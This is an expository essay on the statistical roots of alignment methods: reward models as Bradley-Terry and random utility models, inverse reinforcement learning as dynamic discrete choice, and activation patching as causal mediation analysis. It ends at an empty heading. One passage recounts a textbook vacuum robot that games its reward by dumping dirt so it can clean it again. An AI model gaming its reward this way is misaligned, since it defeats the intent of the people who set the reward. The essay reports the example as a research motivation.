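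Ranking players this way takes many matches per player. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) cites a public leaderboard that used 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 chatbots. A reward model typically sees each answer in only one comparison. It can still learn because it computes scores from features of the text, so a judgement about one answer also affects the scores of similar answers. Statisticians had been computing scores from features since 1973, using a weighted sum instead of a reward model's neural network.

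### Where the softmax comes from

Economists derive the formula from a *random utility model*. A person's utility from option i is Uᵢ = rᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a part that the observer cannot see, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. Suppose that the ε's are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which P(ε ≤ t) = exp(−e^(−t)). The probability of choosing option i then takes three steps:

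1. Fix εᵢ = t. Option i beats option j if εⱼ is below t + rᵢ − rⱼ, which has probability exp(−e^(−t) · e^(rⱼ − rᵢ)).
2. Because the ε's are independent, multiply these probabilities over all the other options, and then by the density of εᵢ at t, which is e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)). The exponents add up, and the product is e^(−t) · exp(−S e^(−t)), where S is the sum of e^(rⱼ − rᵢ) over all options, including i itself.
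3. Integrate over t. Substituting v = e^(−t) turns the integral into ∫₀^∞ e^(−Sv) dv = 1/S.

So P(i) = 1/S = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ), which is the softmax. With two options it is the Bradley–Terry formula. Normally distributed noise would give Thurstone's model instead.

Alignment researchers acknowledged these origins. According to Sun and colleagues, who call the 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others seminal for RLHF, that paper justified its formula by a choice rule due to Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise begins its technical account with economists' and psychologists' models of choice. But the older literature contains decades of criticism of this formula, much of it directed at the independence assumption in step 2.

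### Buses and near-duplicate answers

Under the softmax, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(rᵢ − rⱼ), regardless of which other options are available. This property is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA). Gérard Debreu objected to it in 1960, and econometricians usually teach his objection with the red bus/blue bus example.

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The model must keep the car and the red bus equally popular, and the two buses are equally attractive, so it predicts that a third of commuters will choose each of the three options. In reality, drivers have no reason to switch, so half the commuters still drive and a quarter take each bus. The model is wrong because it treats the two buses' ε's as independent, when whatever attracts a person to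 the red bus also attracts them to the blue one.

Almost any chatbot answer has paraphrases that people like equally well, so near-duplicates like the red and blue buses are common. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects a reward model. They asked "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" and collected short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. They also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs of one short and one informative answer picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When each training example instead contained one short answer and three informative ones, accuracy fell below 50%, and the model tended to score the short answers higher.

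Like the buses, the three informative answers split their 70% of the choices, getting about 23% each, while the short answer gets 30%. A softmax can match those shares only by giving the short answer the highest reward.

Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual method of training a reward model on pairs of answers, but it affects some other methods even when they use pairs. In one of these, the reward is the chatbot's own probability of producing an answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible phrasings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. A chatbot fitted to their comparisons would express the more popular idea only 13% of the time.

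### When annotators disagree

If people differed only by independent Gumbel noise, duplicates would do no harm in pairwise data. In practice people have different tastes. Say that 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. C could be a copy of B with a typing error, since everyone places it just below B. When every pair comes up equally often, the results are:

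- A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, an average of 60%.
- B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, an average of 70%.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, an average of 20%.

The best-fitting rewards are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. A chatbot tuned on these rewards would therefore favour B, although most people prefer A to B.

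Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this is general. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their average win rate, which is the order given by the *Borda count*, an eighteenth-century voting rule. To see why, set the derivative of the training loss with respect to one answer's reward to zero. Without regularisation, this gives

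Σ_b P_model(a beats b) = Σ_b P_data(a beats b),

so each answer's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins, and an answer with more wins needs a higher reward.

Without C, the reward model would have ranked A first. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in simulations. With two options, RLHF favoured the majority's choice, but when a third was added, it switched almost entirely to the other original option. Social choice theorists also call this a violation of IIA, although their version of the condition concerns a group's decision, while Luce's concerns ratios of probabilities.

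Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that adding near-duplicate answers can substantially change the rewards that the standard method learns from pairwise comparisons. They also simulated three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance in descriptions of Paris. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original data, but descriptions about art ranked first after they added near-duplicates. Giving less weight to answers that resemble many others kept the averages roughly stable. They designed the experiment to show the problem, and how often it arises in real datasets is an open question.

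Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF would therefore teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which would greatly harm the students who need it. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how much it matters to them, so even unlimited comparisons don't in general identify which answer has the highest average utility.

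Their partial remedy is to estimate a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single score. They trained models on an Anthropic dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of these prompts. In the best version of their method, scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Another version gives each answer a normal distribution with its own mean and variance, a model that Thurstone described in 1927.

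### The econometricians' remedy

Econometricians often handle differing tastes with *mixed logit*. Each person follows a softmax with their own tastes w, and the model averages over the population's distribution of tastes p(w):

P(i) = ∫ [exp(rᵢ(w)) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ(w))] p(w) dw.

Mixed logit solves the bus problem. If half the commuters strongly prefer cars and the other half strongly prefer buses of either colour, the average choice probabilities are a half for the car and a quarter for each bus, even though each person's choices satisfy IIA. McFadden and Kenneth Train showed in 2000 that, under mild conditions, mixed logit can approximate any random utility model as closely as one likes.

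Xu and colleagues wrote down this formula in 2023 and called it a "soft choice model". They cited McFadden's 1974 paper but none of the work on mixed logit, and they left the design of better algorithms to future research. Differences in vocabulary may partly explain the missing citations. *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, points out that machine learning researchers call a mixture of logits a "mixture of experts".

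*MixDPO* (2026) later brought mixed logit, under its econometric name, into methods that train a chatbot directly on preferences. It uses mixed logit to model differences in how strongly people express those preferences.

Mixed logit could represent both the 60% and the 40% in the example above, but someone would still have to decide whose preference should win. The data may also fail to identify the distribution of tastes. Procaccia and colleagues prove that with two annotators and two answers, no algorithm can always recover the average reward, even from unlimited data. Comparing more answers or recording who made each judgement can help.

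### Confounding by users' objectives

Differences between annotators do more damage when they also affect which prompts the annotators judge. Someone testing whether a chatbot is harmless will write provocative prompts, while someone who wants help will write ordinary requests. The person's objective then influences both the prompt and the preference, which makes it a confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, say that they are the first to address this problem explicitly in reward modelling.

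They used the same Anthropic data and added synthetic labels showing which answer a person with the other objective would have chosen. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, varying how often the type of prompt matched the annotator's objective, from 50% (no confounding) to 100%. They trained three kinds of reward model on each set, all of which used the annotator's objective. The simplest took the objective as an extra input. The second computed a shared summary of the text and had a separate output for each objective. The third added an adversary, a network trained to predict the objective from the summary, and was itself trained to keep information about the objective out of the summary.

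The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, on new examples where prompt and objective did not match. Guessing would score 50%.

| Matching prompts in training | Simple model | Separate outputs | Separate outputs and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0 | 62.9 | 63.7 |
| 80% | 56.7 | 58.6 | 61.3 |
| 90% | 55.9 | 56.3 | 58.9 |
| 100% | 54.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 |

On matching examples, the simple model's accuracy rose from 60.9% to 64.1% as the confounding increased. A developer who tested only on data like the training set would therefore have thought the model was improving.

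The adversary helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples. When every example matched, no design did much better than guessing. Real developers are worse off, because they usually don't know their users' objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning prompts at random where possible, and econometricians would also look for an instrumental variable.

### Is the right order enough?

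Sun and colleagues defend simple reward models by arguing that a developer who wants the best answer needs only the correct ranking. Any increasing transformation of the true reward gives that ranking, so it hardly matters whether the noise is Gumbel or normal. They also drop the Bradley–Terry formula and train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an answer won, ignoring which answer it was compared with. A theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues gives this view some support. If hidden context adds independent noise to every answer's utility, and the noise has the same reasonably well-behaved distribution for each answer, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility.

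This is a good reply to worries about the exact shape of the noise, but it doesn't solve the problem of disagreement. Sun and colleagues assume that each answer has a single true utility, and in the example with A, B and C the ranking itself goes wrong. The size of the rewards can matter too, because RLHF usually penalises a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Under this penalty, the ideal chatbot produces each answer with probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but makes the chatbot favour high-scoring answers more heavily.

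### A formula without its critics

Alignment researchers openly borrowed the formula for reward models from the statistics of choice, but they were late to take up the criticism of it. Debreu objected to the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in 1960, and in 2023 Xu and colleagues were still warning that RLHF algorithms assumed it. The assumption probably did little harm while developers trained reward models on pairs. Ignoring differences in taste did more harm, because a standard reward model treats a lasting disagreement between two groups as noise. Mixed logit, which lets tastes vary between people, would at least have made the disagreement visible.

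Alignment researchers have also added to what they borrowed. They replaced a short list of measured features with a neural network that can score text nobody has judged before. They extended work from 2014 on paired comparisons to show that developers who pool their annotators' judgements are using a voting rule called the Borda count.

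## Inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice

A reward model learns from choices that people make on request, usually between two answers on a screen, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses what people do anyway, such as driving to work. This behaviour is harder to interpret because each choice affects the options a person will have later. A driver may take a slow road only because it leads to a fast one. Economists had a method for this problem, dynamic discrete choice (DDC), more than a decade before machine learning researchers took up the problem.

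### From bus engines to human values

Harold Zurcher managed a fleet of buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided, for each bus, whether to keep the engine and do routine maintenance or replace it. John Rust, a former doctoral student of McFadden's, built the field's best-known model on this case, so the course notes *Rust (1987) Part 1* use it to teach the subject. Rust wanted to infer from Zurcher's decisions how he weighed the costs. His procedure tries different values for the costs in an outer loop. For each set of values, an inner loop solves Zurcher's planning problem and computes how probable his actual decisions would have been.

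Solving the planning problem repeatedly is slow. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid most of that work by first estimating from the data how often people in each situation choose each action. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar worked out how much can be learned about people's preferences from such data.

In machine learning, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterised all the rewards that make a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) optimal. There are always many such rewards; for example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore looked for a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a clear margin.

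People are inconsistent, and their behaviour may not be optimal under any plausible reward. Brian Ziebart and colleagues switched to a probabilistic model in 2008 and used it to predict the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, getting nearly 80% of new trips right. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) extended the model to actions with uncertain results. In one test, two methods learned from five imperfect demonstrations of hovering a simulated helicopter. The margin-based method produced a poor controller, while the maximum causal entropy method produced one that flew at least as well as the demonstrations and often better.

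Alignment researchers became interested in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it is hard to write down a reward that captures what people want. A textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The robot can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Russell proposed that AI systems instead use IRL to learn human values by observing people.

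### One equation, two derivations

Both fields describe behaviour with a *Markov decision process*. In each period a person is in some state s, such as the mileage on a bus engine. They choose an action a, receive a reward r(s, a), and move to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). A reward one period later counts for only β times as much, where β is between 0 and 1. The value of taking action a in state s is then

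Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states and V(s′) is the value of being in state s′.

If people always took the best action, V(s) would be the largest of the Q(s, a). This is the ordinary Bellman equation. It implies that Zurcher would always make the same decision at the same mileage, so a single exception in the data would refute the model. Rust and Ziebart both arrived at a softer version:

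V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), with choice probabilities π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)),

where the sum runs over the actions. The first formula, combined with the definition of Q, is the *soft Bellman equation*, and the second is the softmax. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, V is 1.31 and the person takes the better action 73% of the time.

Economists derive this from information that the researcher lacks. Zurcher might know that the workshop is unusually busy this month. Each action therefore has an extra payoff ε(a) that he can see and the researcher can't. Suppose these payoffs are independent across actions and months, and follow a Gumbel distribution shifted to have mean zero.

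1. Zurcher takes the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). As in the random utility model behind reward models, Gumbel noise makes his choice probabilities a softmax of Q.
2. V(s) is the value he can expect before he learns the ε's, which is the average of the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a).
3. A Gumbel variable with mean zero is below t with probability exp(−c e^(−t)), where c is a constant. All the sums are therefore below t with probability exp(−c e^(−t) Σ exp Q(s, a)).
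4. That is the original distribution moved up by log Σ exp Q(s, a). Its mean was zero, so V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

Ziebart and colleagues began with information theory instead. Many policies would produce the same averages as the observed behaviour, such as the same number of miles on motorways. Out of these, they chose the policy with the most *causal entropy*, which means that its actions are as random as possible given what the person knew at the time. The standard technique for such problems attaches a weight to each average that has to match, and these weights turn out to define a reward. The problem then becomes one of maximising the total reward plus the entropy of the choices. (Their version has a fixed number of periods and no discounting, but the steps are the same.)

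1. In state s, choose probabilities q(a) to maximise Σ q(a) Q(s, a) − Σ q(a) log q(a).
2. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative Q(s, a) − log q(a) − 1 is the same for every action.
3. Hence q(a) is proportional to exp Q(s, a), which is the softmax.
4. Therefore Q(s, a) − log q(a) = log Σ exp Q(s, a) for every action. Putting this back into the first step gives V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a).

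*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the shared equation has exactly one solution. The same reward therefore leads to the same choice probabilities in both models, so a researcher could not tell which model produced any given record of states and actions.

DDC and the entropy model still differ in what they imply about a person's welfare. In both, having two equally good actions available is worth log 2, or 0.69, more than having only one. Economists interpret this gain as the benefit of being able to act on private information. In the entropy model, the gain comes from randomising, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would value that. A Bayesian version of IRL from 2007 treats the randomness as error. It combines the softmax with the ordinary Bellman equation, so it isn't equivalent to DDC when choices have later consequences, but it predicts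 the same behaviour for a one-off choice. In that case, a person who was only making errors would lose nothing if one of the two actions were removed, whereas a person with private information would lose 0.69.

### Two rewards that look the same until the door is locked

Suppose a person lives in two rooms and in each period either stays in the current room or tries the door to the other one. The discount factor β is 0.5. Reward A is 0 for both actions in both rooms. Reward B is 0 for staying in room 1, −1 for trying the door in room 1, 1 for staying in room 2 and 2 for trying the door in room 2. The table shows how often the person would choose each action under each reward.

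| Room and action | Reward A | Reward B | Door unlocked, A or B | Door locked, A | Door locked, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1, stay | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 73% |
| Room 1, try the door | 0 | −1 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| Room 2, stay | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| Room 2, try the door | 0 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 73% |

While the door is unlocked, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour. Under reward B, going from room 1 to room 2 reduces the reward by 1, but being in room 2 is worth 2 more than being in room 1, which exactly offsets the loss after discounting. Leaving room 2 gives 1 more reward than staying, but it gives up the same advantage.

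Once the door is locked, the person stays in the same room whatever they do, so only the immediate rewards matter, and these differ. Suppose engineers watched an indifferent person while the door was unlocked, settled on reward B, and trained a robot on it. In a building with a locked door, the robot would learn to spend most of its time in room 2 trying to get out. Rawat and Rust make the same point about self-driving cars, which might perform well in the city where engineers collected the data but fail on country roads.

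Reward B equals reward A plus a *shaping term*,

Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′),

where Φ is 0 in room 1 and 2 in room 2. Adding a shaping term raises the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and the softmax depends only on differences between actions. Φ can be any function of the state. The example has four unknown rewards, but the data contain only two independent probabilities, one for each room. Unlimited observations of the person would not change that.

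Machine learning researchers knew part of this before Ng and Russell's 2000 paper. In 1999 Ng and colleagues had shown that adding a shaping term to the reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The converse is that two rewards with the same choice probabilities can differ only by a shaping term. Kang credits the converse to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, and says that Haoyang Cao and colleagues gave the corresponding result for entropy-based IRL in 2021. Joar Skalse and colleagues, among others, have also studied how different rewards can explain the same behavior.

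### Anchors and other ways out

The usual solution in econometrics is an *anchor action*, an action whose reward the researcher claims to know in every state. Suppose the reward for staying is 0 in both rooms. In the unlocked-door data, the person stays half the time, so by the softmax formula the value of staying is V(s) − log 2. Staying has reward 0 and leads back to the same room, so its value is also 0.5 V(s). Equating the two gives V(s) = 2 log 2 in both rooms. The person tries the door as often as they stay, and the door leads to a room of equal value, so the reward for trying it must also be 0, and the method recovers reward A.

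If the person has reward B, the anchor is wrong because staying in room 2 has a reward of 1. The estimated reward still fits the data perfectly, but it predicts the wrong behaviour when the door is locked. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction" because it is compatible with any choice probabilities. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", and their warning matters more for anyone who plans to use the reward in new conditions.

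A good anchor comes from knowledge of the situation. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Peter Lee and colleagues examined people who read serialised fiction and pay by the episode. Readers can always quit, and it is reasonable to assume that quitting gives them no reward, then or later. Researchers can also test their assumptions. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin fitted a DDC model to the control group of a field experiment, and it accurately predicted how the treatment group would change its behaviour.

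Another solution is to observe people in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, as long as their transition probabilities differ sufficiently. In the example, it would be enough to also watch the same person with the door locked. This could suit AI developers who can arrange demonstrations under varied conditions.

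Comparing policies in the same environment doesn't require the true reward. If someone follows a policy indefinitely, the shaping terms they collect cancel from one period to the next, leaving only Φ of the starting state, whatever the policy. Rewards A and B therefore give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the door stays unlocked. For such comparisons, *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities in place of the reward. For questions that do need a specific reward, it generalises the anchor by fixing the average reward of a reference policy in each state.

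All of these methods assume that people choose according to the soft Bellman equation. Alignment researchers have good reason to worry about this assumption, because people make systematic mistakes. Someone who maximises a reward behaves the same as someone who minimises the negative of that reward. Researchers can therefore infer values from behaviour only if they also assume something about how people turn values into choices, and an anchor action doesn't supply that assumption.

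Economists also have trouble inferring the rewards of people who aren't fully rational, and Rawat and Rust say that there is relatively little work on it. One example they give is a study of professional tennis players that Rust co-wrote. The researchers assumed that servers want to win the game, inferred what servers believe about their chances with each direction of serve, and concluded that those beliefs were distorted. They could separate beliefs from goals because they already knew the goal, whereas researchers studying human values are trying to find out what the goal is.

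### What machine learning added

One early result shows why machine learning researchers could put identification aside for so long. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gave an algorithm that may never recover an expert's reward but produces a policy that does almost as well as the expert under that reward. Such a policy is enough for a system that will operate in the same environment as the expert. Ziebart and colleagues modelled a simulated mechanic whose repairs might reflect the car owner's costs, the mechanic's profit or the time required. They likewise measured how well their model predicted the mechanic's next action, not how accurately it recovered the motives.

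Later methods dropped the requirement to know the transition probabilities. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published an *adversarial* method, in which one network learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's while the learner tries to fool it. The reward that comes out of this process depends on the training environment. In 2018 Justin Fu and colleagues tried to separate the two by building the shaping term into the network. The network's score for a transition is

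g(s, a) + βh(s′) − h(s),

where g should capture the true reward and h should absorb the rest.

Fu and colleagues tested this by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An ant trained with Ho and Ermon's method failed completely, but one trained on the new method's reward learned to crawl. The experiment tested the econometricians' question of whether an inferred reward still works when the transitions change.

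The result is encouraging, but according to Kang, the method is guaranteed to find the true reward only under four conditions. The reward must depend on the state and not on the action, the outcome of every action must be certain, the possible moves between states must be connected in the right way, and training must reach an exact equilibrium. If any of these fails, the reward is ambiguous again. Without them, the network learns only the logarithm of the expert's choice probabilities, which Hotz and Miller had already shown how to use in 1993. The condition on the reward plays much the same role as an anchor action, but it would rule out most economic applications, where the reward usually depends on what a person does.

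Machine learning's clearest contribution is scale. The Google Maps project, which has 360 million parameters, is the largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of. Rust's original method must solve a planning problem over every possible state, which is infeasible for a road network of that size.

Economists have begun to use these tools. Lee and colleagues applied Fu's method to the fiction readers, with the text of each chapter as part of the state. Nobody could write down a probability distribution over the text of the next chapter, so they relied on recorded transitions. The exit option served as the anchor that Fu's version lacked. In their simulations, making the weaker episodes free kept people reading and could increase later sales. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt (2025) combined Hotz and Miller's approach with temporal-difference learning, which estimates long-run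 values from one recorded step at a time. The software package econirl now offers estimators from both fields.

These estimators avoid modelling the transitions, but Rawat and Rust point out that they still rely on the strong assumption that people's expectations about the future are correct. Flexible IRL methods have also generally lacked valid confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference* provides them for a broad class of questions, including how well a person would do with fewer options, and lets researchers use machine learning to estimate the choice and transition probabilities.

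### A rediscovery by another route

Another set of course notes, *RL vs IRL; McFadden's Binary Choice*, calls maximum entropy IRL a rediscovery of Rust's 1987 algorithm. The evidence supports this for the soft Bellman equation. None of the 22 references in the 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues is on dynamic discrete choice, though the paper's opening paragraph mentions econometrics as a field that uses maximum entropy. The references do include a 1964 paper by Rudolf Kalman, which began a separate tradition in control theory of inferring the goal behind a controller's actions. This doesn't show what other IRL researchers, including Ng and Russell, knew. The equation also kept reappearing. Rawat and Rust mention a 2024 paper that again derived the softmax policy from Gumbel shocks.

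Both algorithms use the same two loops, but Rust solved the inner problem with a version of Newton's method, while Ziebart and colleagues solved it by working backwards from the last period.

IRL researchers always knew that many rewards fit the same behaviour. But because they missed the older work, they lacked a full account of this ambiguity, which econometrics had had since 2002, and they did not routinely ask which predictions it affects. They also kept solving the planning problem at every step of training, although Hotz and Miller had found a way to avoid this in 1993.

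But the second derivation gave a reason to use the softmax without assuming Gumbel shocks. Ziebart and colleagues proved that their policy has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by the log of the probability given to each action, when one knows only the averages it has to match. Economists gain more from the data they can now use, such as the text of a novel, which would have been far too complex for the methods of 1987.

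## Activation patching and causal mediation analysis

Unlike economists, who can't look inside a person's head to learn the person's goals, researchers who study a neural network can read every number it computes. This work, called interpretability research, could help developers monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). One of the field's main tools is *activation patching*, in which researchers replace a component's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its value from another input and measure how the model's answer changes. Epidemiologists have studied the logic of this experiment since 1992, and they call it causal mediation analysis.

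### One pair of prompts

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, wanted to know which parts of a language model produce gender stereotypes. When GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, reads "The nurse said that", it gives "he" a probability of 3.1% as the next word and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Changing one word makes the ratio more than 90 times larger. Patching shows how much of that change can pass through a particular component:

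1. Run the model on "The man said that" and save the component's activation.
2. Run the model on "The nurse said that", but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue from there.
3. Compare the new ratio with the original 0.14.

If the ratio rose to 0.28, for example, the component could double it on its own. Vig and colleagues patched single neurons in this way. In a similar experiment they patched attention heads, which move information from one word to another. GPT-2 small, the version they studied most closely, has 144 heads, and patching 10 of them had as much effect as patching all 144.

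In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used the approach to find where a larger version of GPT-2 recalls facts. The model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers added random noise to the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", which usually stopped it from giving the right answer, and then restored one activation at a time to its original value. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

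### Direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues explain their method with an example from Judea Pearl. A drug gives some patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which statisticians call the *mediator*.

Let a stand for taking the drug and a′ for not taking it. M(a) is the amount of aspirin a patient takes while on the drug, and Y(a, M(a)) is the patient's health. The definitions are:

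- *total effect*: Y(a, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′))
- *direct effect*: Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a′)), the effect of the drug if the patient took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it
- *indirect effect*: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′, M(a′)), the effect of changing only the aspirin, by as much as the drug would have changed it

James Robins and Sander Greenland called this direct effect "pure". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted their definition in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) but called the effect "natural".

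These effects are very hard to measure in medicine. Y(a′, M(a)) is the health of a patient who doesn't take the drug but does take the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient spends some time on the drug and some time off it, can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. The trial may show how much aspirin patients take when they are on the drug, but not what that much aspirin would do without the drug. Pearl needed assumptions about how a patient's outcomes under different conditions relate to one another, and these were stronger than the assumptions Robins and Greenland had made.

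In a network, the three steps above compute the indirect effect directly. With the nurse prompt as a′ and the man prompt as a, overwriting the activation produces Y(a′, M(a)). Vig and colleagues point out that they can run the same sentence under any intervention, whereas each patient provides only one outcome.

### Causal tracing, interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Vig and colleagues used the statisticians' term, *causal mediation analysis*, in their title and credited Pearl as well as Robins and Greenland. Later papers gave the method other names. Atticus Geiger and colleagues used the term *interchange intervention* in 2021, and Meng and colleagues called their version *causal tracing*, though they also credited Pearl and Vig's group.

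Geiger's group used patching to test whole explanations, an approach called *causal abstraction*. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that they think the network follows, match its variables to parts of the network, and check whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. In 2022 Lawrence Chan and other AI safety researchers introduced *causal scrubbing*, which also tests explanations by swapping activations between inputs. One researcher suggested in an online discussion that causal scrubbing might duplicate the work of Geiger's group, but said they hadn't looked too closely.

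To see how far the two methods overlap, suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that component H holds the sum of the first two. For the input 1, 2, 3, the answer is 6.

- An interchange intervention might give H its value from the input 4, 5, 6, where the first two numbers add up to 9. The explanation predicts that the answer will change to 9 + 3 = 12.
- Causal scrubbing might give H its value from the input 0, 3, 8, where the first two numbers again add up to 3. The explanation predicts that the answer will stay at 6.

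Causal scrubbing also replaces whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from other inputs, and the answer should again stay the same. Geiger's group published the same basic operation first, but they looked for a predicted change, while Chan's group looked for a predicted lack of change, so the two tests are closely related but not identical. The dates alone don't show whether Chan's group arrived at causal scrubbing independently.

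### Patching in two directions

Researchers usually call the prompt that produces the behaviour *clean* and the altered prompt *corrupted*. They can patch in either direction. *Denoising* means running the model on the corrupted prompt and restoring one component to its clean value, as Meng and colleagues did. *Noising* means running it on the clean prompt and giving one component its corrupted value, which is now the more common choice. The two methods can give completely different results about which components matter when a component has a backup.

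Suppose two components each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the model answers correctly (a score of 1) if at least one of them outputs 1.

| Run | First component | Backup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising the first component | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Denoising the first component | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Noising the component leaves the score at 1, an effect of 0, so the component appears useless. But denoising it raises the score from 0 to 1, which makes it appear to account for the whole difference in score.

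In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), the difference between the two measurements is called an *interaction*. Writing a for the clean prompt, a′ for the corrupted one, and Y(a) for Y(a, M(a)),

noising effect − denoising effect = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′).

For the backup circuit, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. It is negative because the component matters less while its backup is working. If the model needed both components, noising would give 1, denoising would give 0, and the interaction would be +1. Pearl and Dana Mackenzie give a medical example of the second case, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats. A drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together, but neither works alone. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the drug works.

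Epidemiologists already had names for all of these quantities. Denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*, which is the indirect effect defined above. Noising measures that effect plus the interaction, a sum that Robins and Greenland defined in 1992 as the *total indirect effect*. Tyler VanderWeele later studied the interaction itself as *mediated interaction*, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the same formula for it. *The mediating role of the venules between smoking and ischemic stroke* applies this split to smoking, which widens small veins called venules. The pure indirect effect is the part of the stroke risk that wider venules would cause even without smoking, and the mediated interaction is the part they cause only in combination with smoking.

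The choice of baseline is more arbitrary for prompts than for drugs, because not taking a drug is a natural baseline and a pair of prompts often doesn't have one. Swapping the labels "clean" and "corrupted" turns noising into denoising and reverses the sign of the effect.

Vig and colleagues noted that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect only under a no-interaction condition. They found that this condition roughly held for attention heads, but that neurons interacted strongly. In GPT-2 small, patching all the neurons at once had an effect of 112.3, while the effects of patching them separately added up to 4.0. Statisticians had run into the same difficulty, and *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* warns that the effects of separate paths don't in general sum to the total.

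### How often the two directions disagree

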